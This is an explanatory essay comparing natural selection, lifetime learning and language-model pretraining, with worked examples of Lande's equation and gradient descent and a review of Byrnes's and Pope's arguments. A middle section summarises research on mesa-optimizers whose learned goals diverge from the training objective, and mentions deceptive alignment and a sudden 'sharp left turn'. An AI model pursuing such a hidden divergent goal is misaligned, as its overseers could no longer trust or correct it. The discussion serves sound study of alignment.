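# Evolution, lifetime learning and pretraining as levels of optimization

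## The processes that shape a brain and the processes that train a language model

Natural selection shapes animal brains over many generations, and learning changes each animal's brain within its lifetime. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also takes shape in stages. Researchers design it, a training procedure sets its internal numbers, and the finished model then adapts to whatever text a user gives it. Writers on AI often compare these processes to draw conclusions about AI from what biologists know about animals. They disagree about which stages correspond, mostly about training, which some liken to natural selection, some to a lifetime of learning, and some to a blend of the two.

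### From genes to behaviour

Natural selection acts on genetic differences between animals of the same species. Variants that help their carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) likens this process to reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a reward strengthens whatever earned it. Here the reward is the number of offspring. On Zador's account, evolution succeeds only because it draws on an enormous amount of data, namely the life experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

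Selection changes a brain only indirectly, by changing the genome that builds it. In a very simple animal the genome could in principle list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A human genome has no room for such a list, and Zador's arithmetic shows by how much. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, its chemical letters, which hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ synapses each, so some 10¹⁴ connections. To name the target of one connection among 10¹¹ candidates takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, and a full wiring list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. At two bits per letter the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹, which is too little by a factor of roughly 600,000. (Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude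 or more, which rounds it up slightly.)

The genome holds wiring rules. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. A grid has no useful skill by itself, so Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short recipe could also produce a network that does. They trained an artificial neural network of some 600,000 adjustable connections to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a second network, about 322 times smaller, which served as a genome by generating the connections of the large one. Before any further training, a large network built this way recognised 94% of digits correctly, against about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for one with random connections. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a 92-fold compression gave 76% at the start, against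 89% after full training. The photograph networks started out more accurate than networks trained from scratch but learned no faster. Shuvaev and colleagues used the same efficient training method for the large and small networks, and do not offer it as a detailed model of evolution or of learning.

Animals begin life with skills. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

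Lifetime learning adds what the genome does not specify. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) defines learning, as biologists do, as a change in the nervous system that comes from experience and shows in altered behaviour. Rat pups form a mental map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but what each map contains depends on where the rat is. An animal stores what it learns in its own synapses. Its offspring inherit its genes, but what it learned is lost when it dies unless culture (teaching, imitation, writing) passes it on. An adult acts on both what it inherited and what it learned, and it keeps learning as it acts.

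### From design choices to a running model

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses.

Before training a language model, researchers choose its architecture (how the weights connect and what arithmetic combines them), its training data, and settings such as the size of each training step. Most developers publish only some of this, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of it for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose its recipe by training small models and comparing their scores. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tests, so the team pooled related tasks, devised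 substitute measures and dropped some of the noisiest tests.

At larger companies this exploration costs more than the training that follows it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The error bars are wide, but at all three companies most of the money went to other things, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

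Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and the process repeats with the next batch. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Ettinger and colleagues then continued training on two much smaller collections, one rich in mathematics and code and one of long documents, which brought the total pretraining time to about 47 days.

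Post-training took about nine more days. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers in fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The team ran each stage several times with different settings.

After release, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, but the model still adapts to what it reads, which researchers call in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled an early case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through numbers it had never seen, though he said the results were "not great". This adaptation doesn't change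 the weights, and it disappears once the list leaves the model's context, the stretch of text it can take in at one time.

### Loops inside loops

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that runs over generations and learning as an inner loop that runs within one life. More generally, the outer loop slowly changes a system, and the inner loop runs inside each version of it. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives a machine example, a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Its inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves. Its outer algorithm, probably some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to play better.

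"Outer" and "inner" are relative terms, and much of the disagreement about training comes from this. Gradient descent is the outer loop around a model that adapts to its context, and the inner loop of a slower process in which researchers train a model, look at the result, change the recipe and train another. Training is therefore in the middle of at least three levels, so a writer comparing it with biology's two loops, evolution and lifetime learning, can match it to either one.

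In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the comparison with evolution the form that became standard in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. They hoped to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which came out of earlier discussions about humans and evolution.

Their replacement starts from the word *optimizer*: a system that searches through possible plans, outputs or the like for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is one, since it searches for weights that lower the error, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for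 ways to reach a goal. (They gloss *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*.)

A model's goal may differ from the training objective. Suppose a program trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. It scores equally well whether it has learned to seek doors or red things, and the difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the model's goal to the training objective *inner alignment*, and matching the training objective to what the programmers want *outer alignment*. These terms concern goals and are distinct from inner and outer loops.

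Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate mesa-optimization. Evolution selects, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on the genes they share. Plants serve that objective with fixed heuristics. Humans plan, but mostly not to spread their genes, and some decide to have no children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers whose goals differ from the objective evolution selected them for. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny."

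The analogy still spread. Byrnes rejects it as a forecast of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he reports that people who think about AGI safety often use it, and he names the 2019 paper as perhaps its most explicit discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) used evolution to explain mesa-optimizers to general readers, with the same paper as its main source.

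### Three ways to pair the stages

The 2019 illustration goes straight from selection to the finished brain, without a separate stage for lifetime learning. If that stage is included, the two processes can be matched in several ways. On the *evolution reading*, training corresponds to natural selection and in-context learning to lifetime learning. On the *lifetime reading*, training corresponds to lifetime learning and the researchers' design work to evolution. On the *mixed reading*, pretraining corresponds partly to evolution and partly to lifetime learning.

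Byrnes prefers to compare training to lifetime learning, and he compares the human genome to the code repository that engineers use to train a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison for lay readers and likens AI companies to evolution. Amodei places pretraining between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Zador made a similar point in 2019, writing that the training of artificial networks must mimic both what evolution learns and what an individual learns. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is wary of such comparisons. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he says that developers are training models to imitate people and their writing on the internet, and that the results are more like ghosts than animals.

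### Compute, costs and cost pressure

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights, and *inference compute* is the number used to run the trained model. Writers differ on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, counts only the final training run. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs that year cost only about $500 million, so the $3 billion must include much more than final runs.

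Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed at inference, or the reverse. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens of training text per weight make the best use of a given amount of training compute. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands, which takes more compute in training but less when the model runs. Olmo 3 used about 170, with 5.5 trillion tokens for 32 billion weights. So-called reasoning models instead use more compute at inference, because they write out chains of reasoning before they answer, as *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* explains. That paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also supported the 2019 paper. Olmo 3 comes in a version that reasons at length and a version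 that answers directly, both built on the same pretrained base.

A cost is also different from a *cost pressure*, which acts only on those whose objective includes the cost. For example, two tenants live in identical flats with equally leaky windows. One pays for gas by the meter, and the other pays a fixed rent that includes heating. Heating either flat with a window open uses the same amount of gas, but only the metered tenant has a financial reason to shut the window. The landlord pays for the other flat's gas, so the pressure falls on the landlord, who may respond by fitting better windows.

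Whether the energy efficiency of brains is evidence that training favours compute-efficient models depends on which stage of AI development corresponds to natural selection, which compute the argument is about, and whether the objective at that stage includes that compute. Some argue that natural selection produced brains that do a great deal on little energy, so gradient descent should also favour models that use little compute internally. If so, this would affect how likely training is to produce mesa-optimizers, since search takes computation that a fixed heuristic does not. But an animal uses energy both to learn and to operate its brain, and a developer uses compute both to train a model and to run it. Efficiency in one of these need not imply efficiency in another.

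## How natural selection and gradient descent each produce a change

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a score in small steps. Biologists describe one step of natural selection with nearly the same equation that machine-learning researchers use for one step of gradient descent. A small worked example of each shows how similar they are.

### One generation of selection

Suppose that in a population of mammals, those with longer shinbones leave more offspring. If we count each animal once per offspring, the average parent's shinbone is 0.2 standard deviations longer than the population average. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ. The offspring inherit only part of this advantage, since some animals have long shins only because they ate well when young. If half of the variation passes from parents to offspring, the next generation's average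 rises by 0.1 standard deviations.

Selection usually acts on several traits at once. Lande's equation, which takes its name from the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, covers that case:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of average traits and Δz̄ is its change in one generation. The selection gradient β is a list of slopes, one for each trait. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines each slope as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the trait's average, so it measures how much faster, proportionally, the population would multiply if that average were slightly higher. G is a matrix (a square table) of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how much two traits vary together, for instance because the same genes affect both.

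For a single trait measured in standard deviations, the selection gradient β equals the covariance between the trait and the relative number of offspring. For shin length, β is therefore positive whenever longer-shinned animals tend to have more offspring, even though nothing in nature calculates it.

The example can also include body mass, with selection favouring long shins and, more weakly, light bodies, so that β = (0.2, −0.1). In this example, each trait has a heritable variance of 0.5, and the covariance is 0.3 because animals with genes for long bones also tend to be heavy.

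| | Shinbone length | Body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gradient | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Change due to selection on the trait itself | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Change due to selection on the other trait | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Total change | +0.07 | +0.01 |

The animals get slightly heavier, although selection favours light ones. The population's step points about 35 degrees away from the gradient and raises the logarithm of mean fitness by about 0.013. With the same variances and no covariance, the increase would have been 0.025. The split into a direct and an indirect part comes from *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of a flowering plant. In *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, biologists set the covariance between tibia length and body mass to zero to see how much the correlation had slowed the gain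 in tibia length.

*A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, describes G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, as scaling the response to selection and deflecting it from the direction in which mean fitness rises fastest. Selection on males can also shift the average female, because sons and daughters share most of their genes. For small steps, G cannot make the response lower mean fitness, because a matrix of variances and covariances never reverses the sign of the gain. It can stop the population from changing if there is no heritable variation in the direction that selection favours.

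Models that use Lande's equation usually assume that many genes affect each trait and that trait values have a bell-shaped distribution. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* also assumes an infinitely large sexual population. Nobody can observe genotypes' distribution directly, so *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* offers a formula that holds for any distribution of genotypes, provided that the fitness function and the environmental effects are bell-shaped. In the wild, biologists often find no change where they expected one, or a change in the opposite direction, because the traits they measured vary together with traits they didn't measure. In the example, someone who had measured only body mass would have predicted lighter animals and found heavier ones.

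### One step of gradient descent

The corresponding equation for a neural network is

Δw = −η∇L

where w is the list of weights and L is the loss, the error on the current batch of data. The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss for each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts a number by the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0.5 and the inputs are 1 and 2, so the prediction is 1.5. The right answer is 3, and the loss, the square of the error, is 2.25. Increasing w₁ raises the prediction by the same amount, and increasing w₂ raises it by twice as much. The slopes of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are therefore −3 and −6. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent raises the weights by 0.15 and 0.30. The prediction becomes 2.25, and the loss falls to about 0.56.

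In a large network, most weights affect the output only through later layers. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, starts from the error and works back through the layers, multiplying together the effects of each layer on the next. One backward pass gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight.

If the loss is minus the logarithm of mean fitness, the gradient step becomes ηβ, which is Lande's equation with the number η in place of the matrix G. The imaginary mammals without the covariance take exactly this step, with a learning rate of 0.5. Evolution's step differs in direction from plain gradient descent's because G stretches and tilts it. The optimizer Adam also turns the step away from the gradient, by rescaling it separately for each weight, but it has no equivalent of the covariance between shinbones and body mass.

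Researchers choose η and can change it during a run, whereas G depends on the population's genetic variation, which selection can deplete. According to Hledík, Barton and Tkačik's *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), breeders who select too strongly get a bigger response at first but a smaller one in the long run, because the population loses genetic diversity.

### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

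Lande's equation takes heritable variation as given. A simpler model starts earlier, with mutation, and leads to gradient descent without a matrix. In this model, a parent's genome is a list of numbers x and its fitness is F(x). The parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant x + ε, where ε is a tiny random change equally likely to point in any direction. Only one of the two survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving rises smoothly with its fitness advantage, F(x + ε) − F(x).

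A tiny mutation ε changes fitness F by about ε·∇F, the size of the mutation times the slope of fitness in its direction. The mutant's chance of survival is therefore about ½ + c(ε·∇F), where c is how sharply survival responds to fitness. The expected change in the genome is this probability times ε, averaged over all mutations. The ½ term averages to zero because every mutation has an equally likely opposite. The other term averages to cσ²∇F, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. So on average, the lineage climbs the fitness gradient with a learning rate of cσ².

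Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, adapted a proof about the motion of physical particles to show that mutation and selection can approximate gradient descent in a neural network. Their procedure makes a small random change to every weight of a single network. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with probability e^(−bΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where a larger b makes the rule stricter. For small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of bσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. The proof does not require a population or a particular network architecture.

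Whitelam and colleagues tested this by teaching a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, using the strictest rule, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss. They compared the two methods after a million steps of gradient descent and ten million attempted mutations in each evolutionary run. Averaged over 1,000 independent evolutionary runs, the weights closely matched those from gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest ones. In a deeper network of 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With a looser rule, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, and only their average followed it, because a typical mutation moved each weight by about 0.00045, while the systematic part of the move was 0.0001 times the slope.

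Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from a population genetics model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In this model, a population is well adapted until its environment changes, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. Kucharavy and colleagues turned the model into an algorithm that makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and keeps the best. They proved that the algorithm's step converges on average to the SGD step as the number of copies goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, provided that the loss surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero.

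The biological model used by Kucharavy and colleagues assumes a genome that already works well. They find a strict parallel with it in the last stages of training and in transfer learning, where developers adapt a trained network to a new task. In their tests on a digit-recognising network, about half of all random changes helped when the weights were random, but none helped at the end of training. When they gave the trained network new categories of digit to learn, the mix of helpful and harmful changes matched the biological model. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the parallel is weakest at the start of a language model's training.

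### Where the equivalence breaks down

Critics of the equivalence first point out that the noise differs. In SGD, it comes from the choice of training examples in each batch and is largest in the directions where the examples' gradients differ most. In the mutation models, it comes from the mutations and is the same size in every direction. Real populations have another source of noise, called drift. For example, a forest fire can kill all the deer that carry a useful mutation. These differences may not matter much for the result. Kucharavy and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise in SGD helped networks perform better on new data, but its exact distribution made little difference.

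A second objection concerns the size of the step. An ordinary gradient step is longer where the slope is steeper, but under the strictest selection rule, Whitelam and colleagues' average step has the same length on any slope, as in clipped gradient descent. The objection applies only when survival depends on a sharp threshold, because with tiny mutations and smoothly varying odds of survival, the learning rate is a constant (cσ² in the derivation above). But both proofs need very small steps, which developers have reason to avoid because, as Kucharavy and colleagues note, large learning rates are important to how well networks trained with SGD generalise.

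The larger gaps are between the models and biology. A genome is a string written in four letters, and its length can change, so fitness has no gradient in the strict sense, only differences between neighbouring strings. Some mutations are much likelier than others, which biases the direction of change. Several mutants often compete at once. Fitness also depends on what other animals do, so the fitness surface changes as a population climbs it. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, but pretraining on a fixed body of text has no such feature.

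Sexual reproduction shuffles genes from two parents, which no step of SGD does. But this shuffling also lets the gradient result hold for many mutations at once if everyone's genes mix thoroughly and fitness stays fixed, because each small mutation then spreads or vanishes according to its own effect on fitness. The mixing condition fails when a population splits into two species that no longer interbreed.

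Conflict within the genome has no counterpart in gradient descent. Some stretches of DNA, called transposons, copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some gene variants get into more than half of their carrier's sperm or eggs, and can spread even if they reduce the carrier's number of offspring. A weight in a neural network cannot increase its own share of the next model, because gradient descent changes it only through its effect on the loss.

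### One score per life

Even where the average step is the same, gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. In the earlier model with two weights, backpropagation found slopes of −3 and −6, so both weights should rise. Mutation changes the weights without using those slopes. Suppose a random change lowers w₁ by 0.1 and raises w₂ by 0.1. The prediction goes from 1.5 to 1.6 and the loss falls from 2.25 to 1.96, so the mutant survives even though w₁ moved the wrong way. The loss is a single score for both changes, so it doesn't show which one helped. An animal's number of offspring is likewise one score for its whole genome.

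More scores can recover the slopes. The table gives the loss for all four ways to change the two weights by 0.1.

| Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 3.24 |

The average loss is 2.00 when w₁ goes up and 2.60 when it goes down, a difference of −0.6 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −3. For w₂ the averages are 1.70 and 2.90, and the slope is −6. Backpropagation gave the same slopes, but this method uses no calculus. An *evolution strategy* trains a network in roughly this way. It scores many randomly altered copies of the network and moves the weights by an average of the alterations, giving the better ones more influence.

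The best-known example is Scalable ES, a 2017 method by Salimans and colleagues. Kucharavy and colleagues report that such methods, given enough computing power, outperformed reinforcement learning on a range of complex tasks, and Whitelam and colleagues call them competitive with gradient-based methods on hard problems of that type. On such problems, it is usually impossible to calculate directly how the reward depends on each weight. Reinforcement-learning methods estimate from many trials which actions earn reward, then use backpropagation to adjust the weights behind those actions, while evolution strategies need only the score. In text prediction, backpropagation gives the exact slopes of the loss on each batch, so nothing has to be estimated by trial. Good results on reward problems are therefore not evidence that random search can match gradient descent on text.

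A random direction is less likely to lie close to the gradient when a network has more weights. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for this chance. One random direction in six falls within 30 degrees of the gradient with two weights, but only roughly one in 10³¹ does with 100 weights. They conclude that no practical population could find the gradient of a modern network by trying random directions.

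They get round the problem because a network does not need to change in that exact direction. SGD's own steps point in widely different directions. In their digit-recognising network, the gradients from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, and the 60,000 training images make about 15,000 such batches. A random change that resembles any of these steps will do, so they estimated that 10 to 100 copies per step would be enough. With 20 copies, a network of 9,854 weights passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but far below the 98% that Shuvaev and colleagues' fully trained network, with about sixty times as many weights, reached on handwritten digits.

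Researchers disagree about how many altered copies a network with billions of weights would need. According to Kucharavy and colleagues, Salimans and colleagues suggested that the number depends only on how many independent directions matter to the task. Kucharavy and colleagues expect the total number of weights to matter, because networks store the same feature in several redundant ways. They also argue against averaging the altered copies, because the helpful changes in their tests pointed in unrelated directions. That argument is weak because each helpful change has a small component along the gradient, and when many changes are averaged, those components reinforce each other while the unrelated parts shrink.

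### How much a generation can learn

Hledík and colleagues calculated a limit on how much information selection can add to a genome. They measure this information by comparing the populations that would evolve with selection to those that mutation and chance alone would produce. A position in the genome holds 2 bits if selection always fixes one particular letter there, and none if selection has no effect on it. Weak selection at many positions can add up to a lot of information.

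The information gained in one generation cannot exceed k × N × C. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, in which selection acts on both parents. C measures, in bits, how unequally different genotypes reproduce. If half of the animals leave no offspring and the rest leave twice the average, entirely because of their genes, C is 1 bit. C is limited because an animal can have only a limited number of offspring.

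For humans, Hledík and colleagues assumed an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, or 0.06 bits per birth. Over a million generations, this adds up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the genome could hold. They think selection is unlikely to have gained this much, since some of it was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changes in its direction could have undone earlier gains. Older estimates put the limit near C, lower by a factor of N, because they assumed that chance played no role. The higher limit can be reached only when selection on each gene is weak.

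Sex is much of the reason that so few scores can shape so many genes. In the table of four losses, w₁ went up with both a good and a bad change in w₂, and averaging separated the effects of the two weights. Recombination separates the effects of genes in the same way, by placing each variant in many different bodies over the generations. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes that recombined freely. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, through very small differences in reproduction. When they removed recombination from a similar simulation, selection maintained less information at every level of C.

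So one life gives more information than whether a single gene is useful, but still very little. A single backward pass through the larger Olmo 3 model gives 32 billion slopes, one per weight. The two figures are in different units. Hledík and colleagues' bits measure how far selection has moved a population away from chance, while the slopes are rough, overlapping estimates from one batch of text. Still, each slope shows which way to move a particular weight, and a population can get that information only by comparing many lives, which involves deaths that gradient descent does not require.

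### The same rule in brains and bacteria

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, see the likeness between these processes as a clue to how brains work. They call evolution a blind fitting process and argue that brains also learn to perceive and act by brute-force fitting. In their view, this mindless optimization produces what looks like elegant design. They place brains and artificial networks in one family of models, with very large numbers of adjustable connections fitted to very large numbers of observations. They argue that such models interpolate, handling a new case by its position among the cases they were fitted to, rather than learning simple rules that a person could read off.

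If that is right, there is less reason to expect a trained network to contain a tidy theory of its subject. The description applies to evolution, brains and artificial networks alike, so it does not help decide whether pretraining is more like evolution or lifetime learning. A language model fitted to text by gradient descent could resemble a species fitted to its habitat or a child fitted to its surroundings.

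*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the online forum LessWrong, looks at what each process changes. Natural selection changes the brain's architecture, starting connections and learning rules. One such rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the timing of the signals on either side of it. Researchers choose gradient descent as the learning rule of an artificial network, just as they choose its architecture. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to a learning rule that evolution produced, and comparing it with evolution itself confuses the rule with the process that produced it.

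Byrnes replied that he basically agreed that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. He added that another school of thought, which he associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. This disagreement is about biology, so proofs about update rules aren't relevant to it. Charlie Steiner replied that future AI systems may do much more learning about how to learn, for which evolution might be the better comparison.

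A third reply instead compared gradient descent to the swimming of the bacterium *E. coli*. When its flagella (the threads that drive it) turn one way, they bundle together and the cell swims in a fairly straight line. When they turn the other way, they pull in different directions and the cell tumbles. The cell swims straight more when it detects more food, so it drifts towards richer water in a rough version of gradient ascent. But this happens within one life, changes no genes and teaches the cell nothing that it keeps. Evolving populations, swimming bacteria and networks in training all follow gradients, so this similarity doesn't show whether training corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime of learning.

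## The case for matching training with learning in a lifetime

The update rules are not enough to determine which biological process training resembles, so writers who favour the comparison with lifetime learning also ask who designs the learner, how much knowledge it starts with, and what remains when it dies.

### Who does the design work

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes grants that evolution and machine learning both have two layers, an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. He objects to a stronger comparison, which he defines by three criteria:

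1. People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so the engineers cannot explain how the result functions.
3. The finished AGI is the inner algorithm alone, which can answer a hard question with the outer one switched off.

Evolution and the human brain meet all three criteria. Nobody helped evolution design the brain, and people can solve hard problems without further natural selection. Byrnes argues that AGI will fail at least one of the criteria. If an automatic search only tunes a few settings, such as the number of layers, people have done the design work and the second criterion is not met. If the system has to keep editing itself while it works on a problem, the third is not met. He thinks human learning works this way and expects AGI to do the same.

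He therefore proposes another comparison, which he calls "genome = code". His example is again a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code repository for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution is missing from the table because the engineers who write the code do its job.

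Part of the case for this is historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed generations of aeroplanes, and people also wrote the learning algorithms in common use. Byrnes also explains why this should continue. Automatic search is the best way to build a program that is cheap to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is a good example, since it runs thousands of times a second and has to cope with every shape and colour of truck. A learning algorithm is the reverse. It can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves. (He also expects a learner found by blind search to run much less efficiently than one that people designed.)

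A commenter on the essay objected that search does sometimes invent learning algorithms, citing a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that, by his count, the search had supplied at most 104 bits, on top of what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had made sure the known method was among the options. Another commenter argued that training resembles evolution because it determines the large-scale layout of a network, with vision in one region and language in another. Byrnes guessed that specifying the layout of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, which people could find by small searches or copy from anatomy. His first reply is convincing about that paper,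 but his second depends on a number that he says he doesn't really know.

### Five ways to come by knowledge

Byrnes then asks how an AGI would acquire its common-sense picture of the world, and separates five cases.

| Case | Where the knowledge comes from | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inner and outer algorithms build it together, and learning never stops | How people learn, and a very plausible route to AGI |
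| 2 | The inner algorithm builds it alone and from scratch, and the outer one edits that algorithm and restarts it | How evolution produced the human brain |
| 3 | As in case 2, but developers carry the knowledge over between versions | Needs a store of knowledge that people designed |
| 4 | People write the starting knowledge and the inner algorithm extends it | Also needs human design |
| 5 | The outer algorithm builds the starting knowledge and the inner one extends it | No precedent in nature, but the best hope for the evolution comparison |

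Case 2 is the closest to biology, but Byrnes thinks it is too slow for engineers. A child needs years to build up common sense, and Byrnes expects each run of an early AGI to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. A few dozen runs would give the outer algorithm only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but far too little to invent a new way of learning. Programmers would instead inspect each run, guess what went wrong and rewrite the code themselves.

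Case 5 matters most for language models. Byrnes says that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fit at least part of it. Training had given the model a great deal of knowledge, and it could figure out some more by itself, but only so much text fits in its context, which limited how far it could go. He doubted that this could be taken all the way to AGI, for two reasons.

Matching training with evolution instead raises two problems. The first concerns incentives. Suppose that training rewards a model for reading a biology textbook and passing a quiz on it. The model can pass by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it already knows, the less it gains by learning. Evolution did not have this problem because the genome is too small to store the book's contents. The second problem is that developers would have to solve the same hard problem twice, once in a learning algorithm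 that they write and once in an algorithm that training finds and nobody understands.

Byrnes called this the weakest link in his case analysis. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could already read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, which looks like learning. If models can do that well enough without changes to their weights, his case against the evolution comparison is much weaker, and so is the forecast he drew from it. His account of where human knowledge comes from does not depend on that case or the forecast.

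### A billion updates, then deletion

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by counting learning steps. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead. People who expect it point out that evolution spent a very long time on animals before human abilities took off, and that the takeoff came from the brain, a faster learner that evolution had built. They argue that gradient descent could build a similar learner inside a model. Pope replies that the human takeoff had a particular cause that AI training lacks.

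His argument begins with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation take billions of learning steps between them over their lives. When they die, everything they learned is lost. Selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts again. In humans, the old also use culture to pass on part of what they learned, which improves the "training data" of the young.

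Pope then estimates how much difference this makes. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates (more precisely 1.26 billion, since 20 years is about 631 million seconds). Evolution makes one update in the same period. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, the equivalent of about 126,000 updates survives each generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

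The figure of 100,000 is uncertain because Pope assumes the retention rate and treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection across a whole population, though he thinks the brain's updates are probably better. Hledík and colleagues calculated a limit for humans of 600 bits per generation. If each brain update stores one bit, the 126,000 updates that survive from one life hold about 200 times that limit. If each stores a thousandth of a bit, one life falls below the limit, although a generation contains many lives. Culture is very probably much faster than genetic change, but this calculation doesn't show by how much.

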